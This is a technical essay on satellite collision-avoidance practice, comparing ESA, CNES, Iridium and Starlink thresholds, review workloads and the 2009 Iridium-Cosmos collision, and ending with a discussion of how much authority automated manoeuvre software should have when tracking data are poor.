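Merz, Bastida Virgili and Braun, in *Risk reduction and collision risk thresholds for missions operated at ESA* (2019), call the usual threshold of 1e-4 a "quasi-standard" and suspect that operators often apply it without scrutiny. ESA works out its own thresholds by comparing the risk it would ignore with the manoeuvres it would have to make. A program called ARES estimates both while engineers are still designing a mission. It combines a model of the debris population with the satellite's size and the typical uncertainties in tracking data, and calculates how many conjunctions a year to expect at each level of Pc. For a threshold T:

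Share of risk removed = (sum of Pc for events above T) ÷ (sum of Pc for all events with tracked objects)

Manoeuvres per year = number of events above T in a year

The first formula assumes that a manoeuvre removes all the risk of the event that prompted it. ESA normally looks for a threshold that removes 90% of the risk. Its analysts repeat the calculation with different warning times, tracking accuracies and mission end dates, and choose a threshold that reaches 90% in all or most of the runs. They don't usually set a firm limit on the number of manoeuvres, but an operator with little fuel could fix that number first and accept the resulting reduction in risk.

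The best-known result comes from 2017. Merz, Bastida Virgili and colleagues, in *Current Collision Avoidance service by ESA's Space Debris Office*, reported that a threshold of 1e-4 one day before TCA removes about 90% of the risk for ESA's missions in low Earth orbit, at a cost of one to three manoeuvres a year. The 2019 paper shows how far this depends on the mission. These are its figures for a large satellite at about 600 kilometres:

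| Time from last catalogue update to TCA | Threshold | Risk removed | Manoeuvres a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1e-4 | 95% | 3 |
| Half a day | 1e-4 | More than 98% | 1.7 |
| Half a day | 5e-4 | About 95% | 0.8 |

An operator who can wait for fresher data therefore gets the same 95% risk reduction with a threshold five times higher and about a quarter of the manoeuvres. At a threshold of 1e-4, a satellite at 520 kilometres would manoeuvre 2.9 times a year, compared with 1.8 times for one at 720 kilometres. The higher satellite has more risk before manoeuvres but less after them, because air drag makes orbits at the lower altitude harder to predict. The method does not work well with poor tracking data. Near 800 kilometres, operators using the less accurate public catalogue would have to choose between an impractical number of manoeuvres and a risk reduction below 50%.

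Actual practice has stayed within the 2017 range. ESA's *When debris disaster strikes* (2021) reports that each of the agency's Earth observation missions made an average of two avoidance manoeuvres a year. ESA (2025) reports that more events trigger avoidance procedures in low orbits every year.

In 2019 Merz and colleagues, like NASA's analysts, expected the new military radar to enlarge the catalogue greatly, which would demand more manoeuvres than many missions could make at the old thresholds. Repeating the analysis would lead to higher thresholds, a result they considered methodologically correct but "somewhat unsatisfying". Higher thresholds need not leave a satellite less safe, because the newly tracked objects already endangered it before radar could track them. Suppose that a satellite faces 10 units of risk a year and radar tracks the objects responsible for 1 of them. Removing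 90% of the tracked risk leaves 9.1 units. If radar later tracks the objects responsible for 5 units, removing only 80% of the tracked risk leaves 6, even though the operator now accepts 1 unit of known risk instead of 0.1.

### From automatic scoring to a cancelled manoeuvre

ESA's software downloads each message, calculates Pc and texts the on-call analyst when an event needs attention. Merz and colleagues reported in 2017 that analysts examine an event more closely once its Pc reaches 1e-5. ESA calls an event escalated only when analysts have informed the satellite's control team, which for most missions happens if Pc exceeds 1e-4 three days before TCA. Events between these two thresholds fall between the general labels "watchlist" and "escalate", because an analyst may already be studying them. Events below 1e-5 are closest to "no-review", and 88% of all events never exceed 1e-10.

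The lower trigger gives analysts more time to work on events that become dangerous late. Of the events that reached 1e-4, about 8% first did so in the last day before TCA and another 7% in the day before that. A team that began work at 1e-4 would therefore have had less than two days for about one serious event in seven. Most of these late events had passed 5e-5 earlier, and all but a few unusual ones had passed 1e-5. The numbers are small, but they support having an analyst watch events that are still a factor of ten below the action threshold.

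No threshold helps when the first message arrives shortly before TCA. For about 1% of conjunctions, it came less than half a day before. Universe Today reports that the team for Swarm-A, one of three ESA satellites that study Earth's magnetic field, had less than eight hours' notice of a likely debris strike.

An escalation can take almost as much work as a manoeuvre even if the satellite never moves. ESA's *Anatomy of a debris incident* (2017) describes one involving Swarm-A's sister satellite, Swarm-B. On 24 January 2017, debris analysts warned the control team that a 15-centimetre fragment of an old Soviet satellite would pass close by in 39 hours. Control engineers, flight dynamics specialists, debris analysts and the project team planned a 44-second burn to raise the orbit by about 35 metres. They had only two radio contacts before the encounter and uploaded the commands 15 hours before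 it. During the same contact, the satellite transmitted 20 hours of new position data, and new American radar tracking also arrived. The risk dropped well below the threshold, and the mission manager cancelled the burn.

ESA's team for the Sentinel satellites has since automated some of the paperwork. *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC* (Schaus, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes a script that opens a ticket for each escalated event. Staff also write a short report on each one, which takes almost no effort for a simple conjunction.

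### Eight years of alerts for Swarm-A

*Treatment of Epistemic Uncertainty in Conjunction Analysis with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sanchez, Vasile and colleagues, 2024) gives a full count for one satellite, Swarm-A. Between 2015 and 2022, it had 36,072 events. ESA escalated 20 of them and moved the satellite for two. That is about 4,500 events and 2.5 escalations a year, and one manoeuvre every four years.

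Swarm-A thus moved much less often than ESA's average of two manoeuvres a year. Altitude may explain part of the difference. Swarm-A flies at about 511 kilometres, where Merz and colleagues described the environment in 2017 as less dense, while the missions in that average orbit above 600 kilometres. ARES predicted 2.9 manoeuvres a year for a satellite at 520 kilometres, which is closer to Swarm-A's 2.5 escalations than to its manoeuvre count. This may be because ARES counts every event above the threshold as a manoeuvre, whereas an operations team can cancel one when better data arrive, as the Swarm-B team did.

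Counting only the 20 escalations also understates human review, because analysts start work before they inform the control team. In 2017 ESA estimated that a mission like Swarm had several hundred events a year to analyse, about ten of them critical. GMV, a company that develops collision-avoidance technology for ESA, estimated in 2022 that a typical satellite in low orbit had about two alerts a week that needed detailed follow-up by an analyst. That would be about 100 a year, 40 times Swarm-A's rate of escalation. GMV sells automation, and its definition of an actionable alert seems broad.

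A simulation in the 2026 edition of ESA's space environment report suggests a lower figure. It placed satellites of average size in several low orbits and counted the events in 2025 with a Pc above 1e-6 within three days of TCA (ESA, 2026). No orbit had more than about 40 such events. ESA says an operator might increase monitoring at that Pc threshold. An operator planning staff numbers therefore needs to know which stage of review a published count refers to.

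### CNES: sorting by the worst realistic Pc

CNES assumes that the covariances in a message may be wrong in either direction. Its software multiplies the uncertainty of each object by a separate factor and looks for the pair of factors that gives the highest Pc:

Scaled Pc = maximum of Pc(k_p²C_p + k_s²C_s), with k_p and k_s inside realistic ranges

Here C_p and C_s are the covariances of the protected satellite and the other object. The realistic ranges come from the event's history. The software takes the latest message as the reference and measures each earlier prediction's distance from it, in units of the stated uncertainty. If the covariances were right, these distances would follow a known statistical distribution. The software keeps only the factors for which the observed distances match that distribution well enough.

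In the earlier example with a predicted miss of 300 metres, an uncertainty of 1 kilometre gives a Pc of 4.8e-5. If the event's history allowed the uncertainty to be anything from half to twice that size, the highest Pc would be 1.7e-4, at an uncertainty of 500 metres, and the event would move above 1e-4 without any new tracking. Unlike Alfano's maximum Pc, this method varies the uncertainty only within the range the data support. It can also enlarge a covariance that is too small, so it guards against a falsely confident miss as well as against dilution.

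Sanchez and colleagues give CNES's default levels, which individual missions may change. The last column is an interpretation:

| CNES level | Condition | Nearest general label |
|---|---|---|
| High-interest event (red) | Scaled Pc above 5e-4 | Escalate |
| Interest event (orange) | Scaled Pc from 1e-4 to 5e-4 | Watchlist |
| Distance check | Lower scaled Pc, but a miss below 1 km or a radial separation below 200 m | Watchlist |
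| None of these | Lower scaled Pc and larger distances | No-review |

The radial separation is the difference in height. The red level is five times ESA's threshold, but the two are not directly comparable because the red level applies to the highest realistic Pc. CNES raises no alert from messages that arrive about four to five days or more before TCA, but it places an event under study if the event meets one of the conditions. Sánchez, Taillan and Vasile add in *Close encounter decision-making* that the operator bases the final decision on the highest scaled Pc, the time left and the smallest miss distance.

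In one real event, the ordinary Pc and the scaled Pc supported opposite decisions just as CNES had to choose whether to manoeuvre. Analysts had treated the event as high-interest since three days before TCA. About 1.2 days before TCA, a new message gave an ordinary Pc below 1e-5, while the scaled Pc was above 1e-3. CNES decided to manoeuvre at about the same time, 30 hours before TCA. The next three messages agreed better with the scaled value. A team that relied on the newest ordinary Pc would have had a reason to stop preparing a manoeuvre, and would have had to start again with less time once the following messages arrived.

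The French centre also runs a free collision-avoidance service for the European Union with its Spanish counterpart. *Demonstration of EU SST Collision Avoidance Service* (Muñoz, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes the same approach, with levels named INFO, WARNING and ALERT. In April 2024, the service found that the French satellite Pléiades 1B and NASA's Aura would pass close to each other repeatedly over several days, because their orbits were almost the same size. Of these conjunctions, 29 reached at least WARNING and 12 reached ALERT. The French team, NASA's CARA team and Aura's controllers dealt with them as one problem, so multiplying the 29 conjunctions by a standard review time would have greatly overstated the work. Pléiades 1B needed a routine orbit correction anyway, and rescheduling it brought every scaled Pc below 1e-10.

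For the first half of 2024, EU SST, the organisation behind the service, reports more than 12,000 close approaches and nearly 2,190 high-interest events for EU satellites. EU users had 331 satellites registered at the end of May, which gives roughly 13 high-interest events per satellite per year, about five times Swarm-A's rate of escalations. Users agree their own thresholds and the satellites fly in different orbits, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of scaling. High-interest events can take up sensor time as well as analysts' time, because the centres can request extra observations from radars and telescopes. For one satellite near geostationary orbit, 12 sensors contributed measurements.

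ESA has used a similar method where it expected the ordinary Pc to be misleading. When it lowered Sentinel-1B's orbit at the end of the mission, the satellite made large burns twice a week, and uncertainty about their exact size inflated the predicted covariance and diluted Pc. Schaus and colleagues explain that analysts shifted the satellite's predicted position along its path, within limits taken from past operations, to find the closest approach, then scaled the satellite's covariance to find the highest reasonable Pc. This led the team to change one batch of burns because of a conjunction that the usual method would not have flagged. It also produced one warning that came to nothing and a small number of events that only the debris analysts had to monitor. The campaign suggests that a worst-case check with realistic limits need not create an unmanageable workload.

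### Belief and plausibility

ESA treats the latest message as the best available knowledge. For messages that disagree, Sanchez and colleagues propose instead to keep every message as evidence and measure how much of that evidence is compatible with a Pc of 1e-4 or more.

The software takes five numbers from each message, two for the miss distance on the encounter plane and three for the combined covariance. It builds a distribution for each number from all the messages so far, giving later messages more weight if the uncertainty has shrunk. Because there are few messages, it then adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) on either side of the cumulative distribution, where n is the number of messages and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The tests used a confidence level of 50%, which gives a margin of ±0.26 for ten messages and ±0.19 for twenty. At the more usual 95%, the margin for ten messages would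 be ±0.43, which would probably keep more events open.

Next, the software divides the range of each number into intervals. Three intervals for each of the five numbers give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, each with a share of the total weight. Each combination has a lowest and a highest possible Pc. Belief is the total weight of the combinations whose lowest Pc is at least 1e-4. Plausibility is the total weight of those whose highest Pc is at least 1e-4, which includes all the combinations counted in belief. Belief therefore measures the evidence that clearly supports a high Pc, while plausibility also includes evidence that does not rule one out.

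If all 243 combinations have equal weight, and 13 lie wholly above 1e-4, 30 partly above it and 200 wholly below it, then belief is 13/243, or 5%, and plausibility is (13 + 30)/243, or 18%. These are lower and upper bounds on the probability that the correct Pc is at least 1e-4, not probabilities of collision.

The software repeats the calculation for other values of Pc, down to 1e-30, and plots belief and plausibility as two curves. A wide gap between them means that the messages leave Pc very uncertain. The scheme assigns a class based on the time left, the plausibility at 1e-4 and the size of the gap. In the tests, plausibility counted as sufficient if it was at least the weight of a single combination, and the gap counted as small if it was below a tenth of its maximum.

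| Time to TCA | Plausibility | Gap | Class and response | Nearest general label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 days | Any | Any | 3: get more measurements | Watchlist |
| 3 to 5 days | Too low | Any | 4: wait for more data | Watchlist |
| 3 to 5 days | Sufficient | Large | 3: get more measurements | Watchlist |
| 3 to 5 days | Sufficient | Small | 2: prepare a manoeuvre | Escalate |
| 3 days or less | Too low | Any | 5: no action | No-review |
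| 3 days or less | Sufficient | Small | 1: manoeuvre | Escalate |
| 3 days or less | Sufficient | Large | 0: uncertain, with little time left | Escalate |

Class 5 is safe only if the software keeps scoring new messages. In one of the real test events, the class went from 4 to 5 and then jumped to 1 about two and a half days before TCA, when Pc rose above the threshold. ESA manoeuvred in that event.

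The response to Class 0 is less clear. Its definition includes a recommendation to manoeuvre, but in their results Sanchez and colleagues count only Class 1 events as manoeuvres and treat Class 0 events as needing further analysis. The comparison with ESA depends heavily on how Class 0 events are counted.

### Twenty escalations or 293 uncertain events

Applied to the last message of each Swarm-A event, the scheme recommended two manoeuvres, the same number as ESA made, and classed 293 events as uncertain. The matching totals do not show that both methods picked the same two events. They also depend on how large a gap the scheme tolerates:

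| Largest gap that counts as small | Uncertain | Manoeuvre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of maximum | 293 | 2 | 295 |
| 50% of maximum | 154 | 141 | 295 |
| 80% of maximum | 75 | 220 | 295 |

The total is the same in every row because the gap only determines whether a flagged event is classed as uncertain or as needing a manoeuvre. The plausibility threshold determines which events the scheme closes. The scheme closed 35,777 events, or 99.2%, while ESA did not escalate 99.94%. Sanchez and colleagues chose the 10% setting because it separated one of their example events from two others, so the agreement on two manoeuvres is weak support for the scheme.

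The 293 uncertain events amount to about 37 a year, compared with ESA's 2.5 escalations. The added workload depends on how long an analyst spends on each one. If ten minutes with the two curves is enough, reviews take about six hours a year. If each event needs four hours of full analysis, they take about 147 hours, compared with 10 for ESA's escalations. At four hours per event, 20 similar satellites would require more than 2,900 hours a year, nearly two full-time jobs. These review times are assumptions, as nobody has published measurements for this scheme.

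The count at the last message is also an imperfect guide to workload, because by then it is often too late to act. One day before TCA, when ESA usually makes its final decision, 172 events were uncertain, or about 21 a year. But each count leaves out events that became clear earlier, and an analyst may already have spent time on those.

Event 3 in the paper shows what some of this extra work would involve. Its first messages gave a Pc close to 1e-4, and all the later ones gave considerably lower values. ESA took no further action. The scheme placed the event in Class 2, then Class 3 and finally Class 0, because the messages differed so much in the size and direction of the uncertainty. At 1e-4, the event's belief was zero and its plausibility was below 0.2. The CNES event in which the ordinary and scaled Pc diverged also ended in Class 0, but with a plausibility of nearly 1. Sanchez and colleagues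 acknowledge that looking at the curves is enough to tell the two cases apart. The software could do some of that work by ranking Class 0 events by plausibility, so that analysts see events like the CNES one first.

ESA's decision on Event 3 is defensible, because later messages use newer tracking data and shorter forecasts, and a steep late drop in Pc is normal. The scheme gives old messages less weight but never discards them, so it can keep an event open after better data have settled it. It also treats the five numbers as largely independent, so it includes combinations of values that may never occur. Sanchez and colleagues accept that this makes the scheme overcautious.

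However, large disagreements between messages suggest that some of the stated covariances were wrong, and the newest one could be wrong too. In the Swarm-A data, the share of events classed as uncertain rose from 0.5% three days before TCA to 0.8% at the last message. Sanchez and colleagues interpret this as growing disagreement between messages, which a rule based only on the latest Pc would miss. The rise could also occur because the scheme keeps old evidence, and the counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

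The Swarm-A record contains successive predictions but not the true miss distances, so it is not enough to determine who was right. Swarm-A's survival is weak evidence, because even if each of the 293 uncertain events had carried a real collision risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times ESA's threshold, the chance of no collision would still have been about 75%. Precise positions measured after each encounter would let analysts check how often the two objects passed within the stated uncertainties. Without those measurements, there is no independent test of the claim by Sanchez and colleagues that the scheme removes missed dangers without adding false alerts. They suggest building synthetic events with known outcomes, which would allow such a test if the simulated tracking errors resembled the real ones.

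## Iridium and Starlink: fleets with too many alerts to review one by one

Space agencies have few serious events, so they can spend hours on each. In 2009 the communications company Iridium had 66 working satellites and about a thousand predicted close approaches a week. It had no reliable way to tell which approaches were dangerous, and one of them ended in a collision. SpaceX now flies nearly 10,000 satellites for its Starlink internet service and lets software decide when to move them to avoid a collision. The satellites made more than 200,000 of these moves in the six months to May 2026.

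### The collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

Iridium 33 stopped transmitting over Siberia at 16:56 UTC on 10 February 2009, after striking Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian communications satellite, at 11.6 kilometres per second. According to CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009), this was the first known collision between two satellites. By June 2012, the US military had catalogued 2,201 pieces of debris from it.

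CelesTrak's public SOCRATES service listed predicted close approaches for the week ahead. All 14 of its reports in the week before the collision included this pair, but the predicted miss distance ranged from 117 metres to 1.8 kilometres, and it rose from 117 metres on 6 February to more than 1.2 kilometres a day later. The last report, issued two hours before the collision, gave 584 metres, which ranked 152nd among more than 11,000 predicted approaches. Universe Today's *How and why did two satellites collide this week* reported that at least ten other approaches that day had smaller predicted distances.

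Each report on Iridium's satellites listed between 1,007 and 1,095 approaches within 5 kilometres. The approach that ended in a collision ranked from 2nd to 149th across the reports, and 64th on average.

Iridium did not act on such lists because the orbit data behind them were too inaccurate. SOCRATES used the military's public orbit data, which Shepperd, who works for Iridium, describes in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251* as off by 1 to 2 kilometres even before anyone projected them forward. The data also lacked covariances, so operators could not calculate a Pc properly. Shepperd adds that avoiding collisions on this basis would have required an untenable number of large manoeuvres.

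### Whether any threshold would have caught it

CelesTrak's counts allow a rough check of that claim. If predicted misses fall evenly across the plane of the encounter, the number within a given distance grows with the square of that distance. For 584 metres, this rule predicts a rank of about 154 on the full list, very close to the actual 152. Applied to Iridium's thousand or so weekly approaches, it gives these estimates:

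| Move for any predicted miss up to | Moves a week, whole fleet | Reports that would have triggered a move |
|---|---|---|
| 117 m | Fewer than 1 | Only the one on 6 February |
| 584 m | About 14 | The last one, and any with a smaller distance |
| 1.8 km | About 140 | All 14 |

The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) guessed soon after the collision that staying 800 metres clear of debris would mean moving one satellite a week. The same calculation gives about 27 a week across the fleet. The public data also had errors of more than a kilometre, so a satellite that moved a few hundred metres could as easily have moved into danger as out of it, and no distance threshold was workable.

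The military and Iridium each had better data than the public catalogue, but neither had all of it. The military had an accurate catalogue with covariances, which it did not share with Iridium. Iridium knew its own satellite's position and plans. On the day of the collision, Iridium 33 fired a thruster twice, at about 07:10 and 08:00 UTC, for three seconds each time, to raise its orbit by 8.3 metres. This routine adjustment to keep the satellite in formation put it on course for Cosmos 2251. Iridium could not detect this from the public data, and the military had no arrangement for learning about the burns.

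In 2011 the military and Iridium replayed the event from archived data, and Shepperd later recalculated Pc with newer software. Every row below uses the military's tracking of Cosmos 2251. The rows differ in where the data on Iridium 33 come from:

| Data on Iridium 33 | 7 Feb | 8 Feb | 9 Feb | 10 Feb, after the burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military tracking | 1.2e-23 | 9.5e-27 | 2.6e-51 | 4.9e-4 |
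| Military tracking plus the planned burns | 2.8e-15 | 2.4e-11 | 1.0e-8 | 1.1e-3 |
| Iridium's tracking and plans | 1.1e-11 | 7.5e-11 | 1.0e-3 | 7.4e-2 |
| The same with a more cautious covariance | 2.5e-4 | 1.2e-3 | 3.3e-2 | 7.8e-2 |

On 9 February, when Iridium planned the burns, the Pc from military tracking alone was 2.6e-51, lower than any threshold an operator could set. Including the burns in the calculation raised it to 1e-8, which would still fall in NASA's lowest band and below Starlink's present threshold.

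Pc was probably this low because the military's covariance was too small; dilution does not explain it. The covariance put the uncertainty in each satellite's height at less than 5 metres, while the predicted heights differed by about 50 metres, so the calculated Pc was close to zero. Enlarging both covariances within plausible limits, as CNES does, raised Pc to a level that would have prompted action. There were too few archived messages to run CNES's statistical test on those limits.

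With Iridium's own tracking, Pc passed the usual 1e-4 threshold on 9 February, and with the more cautious covariance it was already above that threshold on 7 February. Shepperd concludes that an ordinary threshold and the methods of 2009 would have been enough if the two sides had pooled their data. The figures support this for this event, but the replay cannot show how many harmless approaches the cautious covariance would also have pushed above 1e-4. The replay also relies partly on hindsight, because Iridium adopted that covariance after the collision.

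Pooled data could have helped even after the burns. Iridium had a fresh orbit estimate at 15:24 and needed about 21 minutes to plan and send a new manoeuvre, so the command could have gone out more than an hour before the collision.

By early April 2009, Iridium and the military had sketched a new procedure in which Iridium would send its predicted paths, including planned burns, and the military would return the positions and covariances of objects that came close. Iridium at first accepted a screening volume of only 200 metres by 1 kilometre by 1 kilometre. By 2019 the volume was 2 by 25 by 25 kilometres, more than 6,000 times as large, and results now arrive three times a day. Iridium also designs each routine burn to minimise the collision risk over the next seven days. These changes addressed the cause of the 2009 collision, but they gave operators far more alerts to sort.

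### How a Starlink satellite decides to move

Starlink satellites sort their own collision alerts, according to *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, including several from SpaceX. Every eight hours, the military screens such a large volume of space that its messages give the satellite data on every catalogued object nearby, including objects that would matter only if the satellite changed course.

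About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and looks 48 hours ahead. It plans any burns needed to hold its assigned position, then checks the resulting path against the stored messages. If a conjunction is too risky, the software changes the path and checks again until it finds a safe one. The satellite can freely rearrange routine burns more than 12 hours away, but within 12 hours only the collision-avoidance software may change the plan. A satellite on station typically carries out a burn within about five hours of settling the plan, and sends the details to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

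This arrangement does not fit the three general labels neatly. Events below the threshold are in the no-review group, but events above it trigger a manoeuvre, normally without an analyst studying them first. People set the rules and deal with other operators, but they do not decide most individual events.

In its July 2026 report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses the satellites, SpaceX (2026) gives the threshold as a Pc of 3e-7, or 3 in 10 million, with extra criteria based on miss distance. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the older Gen 1 satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres and the Gen 2 satellites made 142,015, for a total of 207,152, or about 1,140 a day. At that rate, ten minutes of human review for each manoeuvre would take 69,000 hours a year, or more than 40 full-time jobs. Four hours for each, the time assumed for an escalated event in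 earlier examples, would take about a thousand full-time jobs.

### How the threshold fell

SpaceX started at 1e-5, according to Space Intel Report on an early filing, and SpaceX (2022) still used that value a year later. It then cut the threshold to 1e-6, as Pultarova (2024) reported in *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months*, and Kratos' *SpaceX semi-annual update on Starlink network health, failure rate, collision risk* gives the same value for the following half-year. A further cut came in 2025, noted by de Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. At the end of that year, Altagrove's *SpaceX* put the threshold at 3e-7. The same sources give the number of manoeuvres:

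| Six months to | Threshold | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 1e-5 | 2,219 |
| May 2022 | 1e-5 | 6,873 |
| May 2023 | 1e-5 | 25,299 |
| May 2024 | 1e-6 | Nearly 50,000 |
| November 2024 | 1e-6 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | Below 1e-6 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 3e-7 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 3e-7 | 207,152 |

The growth has several causes. At a constant threshold, the count rose more than elevenfold between 2021 and 2023 as the fleet expanded. A quarter of the manoeuvres in the 2022 report were to avoid debris from Cosmos 1408, a satellite Russia had destroyed in a missile test. Hugh Lewis, an orbital debris expert at the University of Southampton, told Pultarova that the doubling in 2024 came mostly from the lower threshold, and that the old threshold would again have led to about 25,000 manoeuvres.

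The latest rise, of 39% in six months, happened with no reported change in the threshold, so other factors must also add work. SpaceX planned to move 4,400 satellites to a lower orbit during 2026, which may have contributed, and some objects require many manoeuvres to avoid. One Chinese satellite caused 1,809 manoeuvres, about ten a day, and the ten objects that caused the most accounted for 13,541 in total. Better data on those ten could prevent more manoeuvres than the whole fleet made in the first half of 2022.

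### Why a fleet needs a lower threshold

Suppose that, after all avoidance manoeuvres, each satellite still has a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 a year from events below its threshold. The operator of one satellite can reasonably ignore this risk, but an operator with 10,000 such satellites should expect a collision about every ten years. To reduce that to one collision a century, the operator would have to cut the remaining risk per satellite by a factor of ten, using a lower threshold, better data or both.

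By Starlink's own counts, the fleet made about 94,000 more manoeuvres in the six months after the 2025 threshold cut than in the six months before. If all of these were for events with a Pc between 3e-7 and 1e-6, ignoring them would have led to roughly 0.03 to 0.09 collisions on average over those six months, or one every 5 to 18 years at that rate. With some 7,000 satellites in orbit, the fleet made about 27 extra manoeuvres per satellite a year. That looks reasonable for the fleet, but a company with one satellite would be wasting its fuel, because it would have to manoeuvre at that rate for tens of thousands of years to prevent one collision.

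This probably overstates the benefit, because the fleet was growing and the distance criteria may have triggered some manoeuvres at a much lower Pc. The calculation also assumes that Pc is well calibrated.

Ten thousand satellites would carry the same total risk if each had a different owner, and debris from a collision would still threaten everyone in nearby orbits. But a fleet operator bears enough of that risk to notice it, and can automate its response. A small operator that needs an analyst for each manoeuvre may lack the resources to use a threshold of 3e-7, even if doing so would make the orbit safer.

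A low threshold also reduces the number of collisions missed because of dilution. In the earlier example with an uncertainty of 1 kilometre, a threshold of 1e-4 missed every direct hit, while 3e-7 misses about 0.6% of them. With an uncertainty of 5 kilometres, 3e-7 still misses about 15%. A low threshold does not protect against an overconfident covariance or a missing manoeuvre plan, the two problems in the 2009 data.

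### Where the work went

Automation removed most of the review work but has drawbacks, one of which is fuel use. Lewis points out that frequent manoeuvres use up propellant and so shorten a satellite's working life. Each satellite averaged 36 manoeuvres a year in Gen 1 and 46 in Gen 2, or three to four a month. MIT AeroAstro's *Is low Earth orbit getting too crowded* describes a study that used ten a month as the point where operating a satellite may become too complicated to be worthwhile. Starlink is well below this limit, which is a judgement about operators in general, and a highly automated fleet might tolerate more.

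Manoeuvres also affect other operators, because each one makes existing forecasts wrong. Pultarova cites a study by the Commercial Space Operations Center that found that the disruption lasts for several days and that a satellite can end up as much as 40 kilometres from its predicted position. Starlink's software sometimes creates a new collision risk beyond the 12-hour period it considers, and Hejduk and colleagues report that SpaceX accepts having to manoeuvre again.

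Coordination still takes human effort. SpaceX contacted other operators hundreds of times in the latest six months. When another satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the arrangement is often that the other satellite moves early if it can, and Starlink keeps the right to move later if the risk remains, so the two operators don't have to contact each other about every step. Under an agreement with NASA, Starlink satellites do all the avoiding, and NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the plan.

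These agreements depend on operators sharing accurate plans. SpaceX complains that some operators provide no predicted paths or contact details, and others send physically impossible paths. Some operators prefer not to deal with a private company, and Altagrove reports that the UN's space office has had to act as a go-between.

SpaceX also reports the events in which its satellites failed to reduce the risk as intended. There were 22 in the latest period:

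| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Poor or missing predictions for a manoeuvring satellite | 2 |
| Outage of the military's data-sharing website | 3 |

That is about one failure for every 9,400 manoeuvres. SpaceX does not give the Pc of these events, so they cannot be converted into a residual risk. All of them began with poor, late or missing data, so a lower threshold would have made little difference. The count also excludes dangerous events that the software never recognised. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), one expert says to expect a collision involving a working Starlink satellite.

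### Messages that arrive too late

A Starlink event shows how a correct early decision can become unsafe. On 28 August 2019, staff at ESA and SpaceX discussed an upcoming conjunction between ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus and a Starlink satellite. Pc was about 1 in 50,000, and both teams judged a manoeuvre unnecessary. New tracking later raised Pc to about 1.7 in 1,000. SpaceX said publicly that a bug in its paging system had kept the on-call operator from seeing messages about the increase. ESA moved Aeolus on 2 September, and the satellites passed safely.

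Leaving the event on the watchlist in August was reasonable, but escalating it depended on a notification reaching one person, which was the weakness. On-board decisions remove that step, but the satellite still needs the latest message, as the three failures during the website outage show.

When satellites from two automated fleets are in a conjunction and both can move at short notice, each may choose a path that is safe only if the other stays put. Something similar may already have happened with a crewed spacecraft. According to Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*, China moved its space station twice to avoid Starlink satellites, and in one case the Starlink satellite also appeared to take avoiding action.

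The military's screening cycle is too slow to prevent this. Newman and Hejduk (2024) explain in *Automating Maneuvers* that an automated satellite needs to share its plan 16 hours before a manoeuvre, in case it misses one eight-hour screening and has to wait for the next. A Starlink satellite may carry out its plan within five hours. NASA faced this mismatch when a shared rocket was due to release Starling, its group of four small self-steering satellites, in the middle of Starlink's orbits. It negotiated a somewhat higher release, but conjunctions between the two groups remained.

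NASA and SpaceX therefore built and tested a prototype that screens a proposed path against the other participants' intended paths, with a target screening time of less than one minute. An operator can submit a path in three ways. Operators submit a candidate path only to see what conjunctions it would cause. A candidate definitive path becomes the satellite's official plan if the screening finds no serious conjunction, and the operator then has to follow it or submit another. The satellite will follow a definitive path whatever the result, for example because it cannot manoeuvre.

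The partners also considered a central rulebook for deciding which satellite must move. They rejected it because operators already make exceptions to even the simplest rules, and because Europe, Japan, India and others are building separate traffic centres that will probably have different rules.

For the live experiment, planned for January to September 2024, the partners would set the action threshold for encounters between Starling and Starlink far below the usual level, so that they could test the system on harmless conjunctions. People would monitor the system, could shut it off, and would handle any serious conjunction by hand. The design is sensible because it tests whether the two systems can agree on which satellite moves without relying on them to prevent a real collision. A one-minute screening would address problems like the one involving the Chinese space station if both sides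 took part, but it would not fix the radar tracking errors behind more than half of Starlink's reported failures.

### How much a machine should do with poor data

Oktenli (2026) argues in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that automated fleets have blurred the distinction between justifying a response and authorizing a machine to choose and carry it out alone. Pc is an estimate, and crossing a threshold may justify a response but does not settle whether the machine should have that authority. Two events with the same Pc can call for different actions if one involves old data, a crewed spacecraft or another satellite that may also move. Oktenli therefore wants operators to decide separately what the evidence is, which action is best and which actions the software may take without asking.

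The central proposal is to give the software less authority as the data get worse. If messages are old, models disagree or contact with the other operator fails, the software could still request new observations, prepare options or carry out the safest response that people have approved for such conditions. It should not gain freedom just because time is running out. Small, reversible adjustments could go ahead within limits set in advance, while larger moves or cases of unclear intent would need stronger evidence, coordination or new human approval.

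Oktenli does not want people to approve every small manoeuvre. At Starlink's scale, approvals taking ten minutes each would occupy eight people around the clock. If 1% came too late, more than 2,000 events in six months would pass without the intended manoeuvre, compared with the 22 that SpaceX reported. An unnecessary small burn uses a little fuel and disturbs some forecasts, whereas a missed burn could, in rare cases, produce thousands of pieces of debris. This is a strong case for letting the software act on routine conjunctions with dead objects.

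The proposal is harder to apply when tracking is poor. NASA's analysts decline to move a satellite when they do not trust the data, but a threshold of 3e-7 makes Starlink satellites move even on weak evidence, which is much of the reason the threshold protects against dilution. Requiring human approval whenever a covariance is large would remove some of that protection, and the reviewer would often have no better data than the software. Approving a small avoidance manoeuvre in advance for these events would keep the protection and still fit Oktenli's rule.

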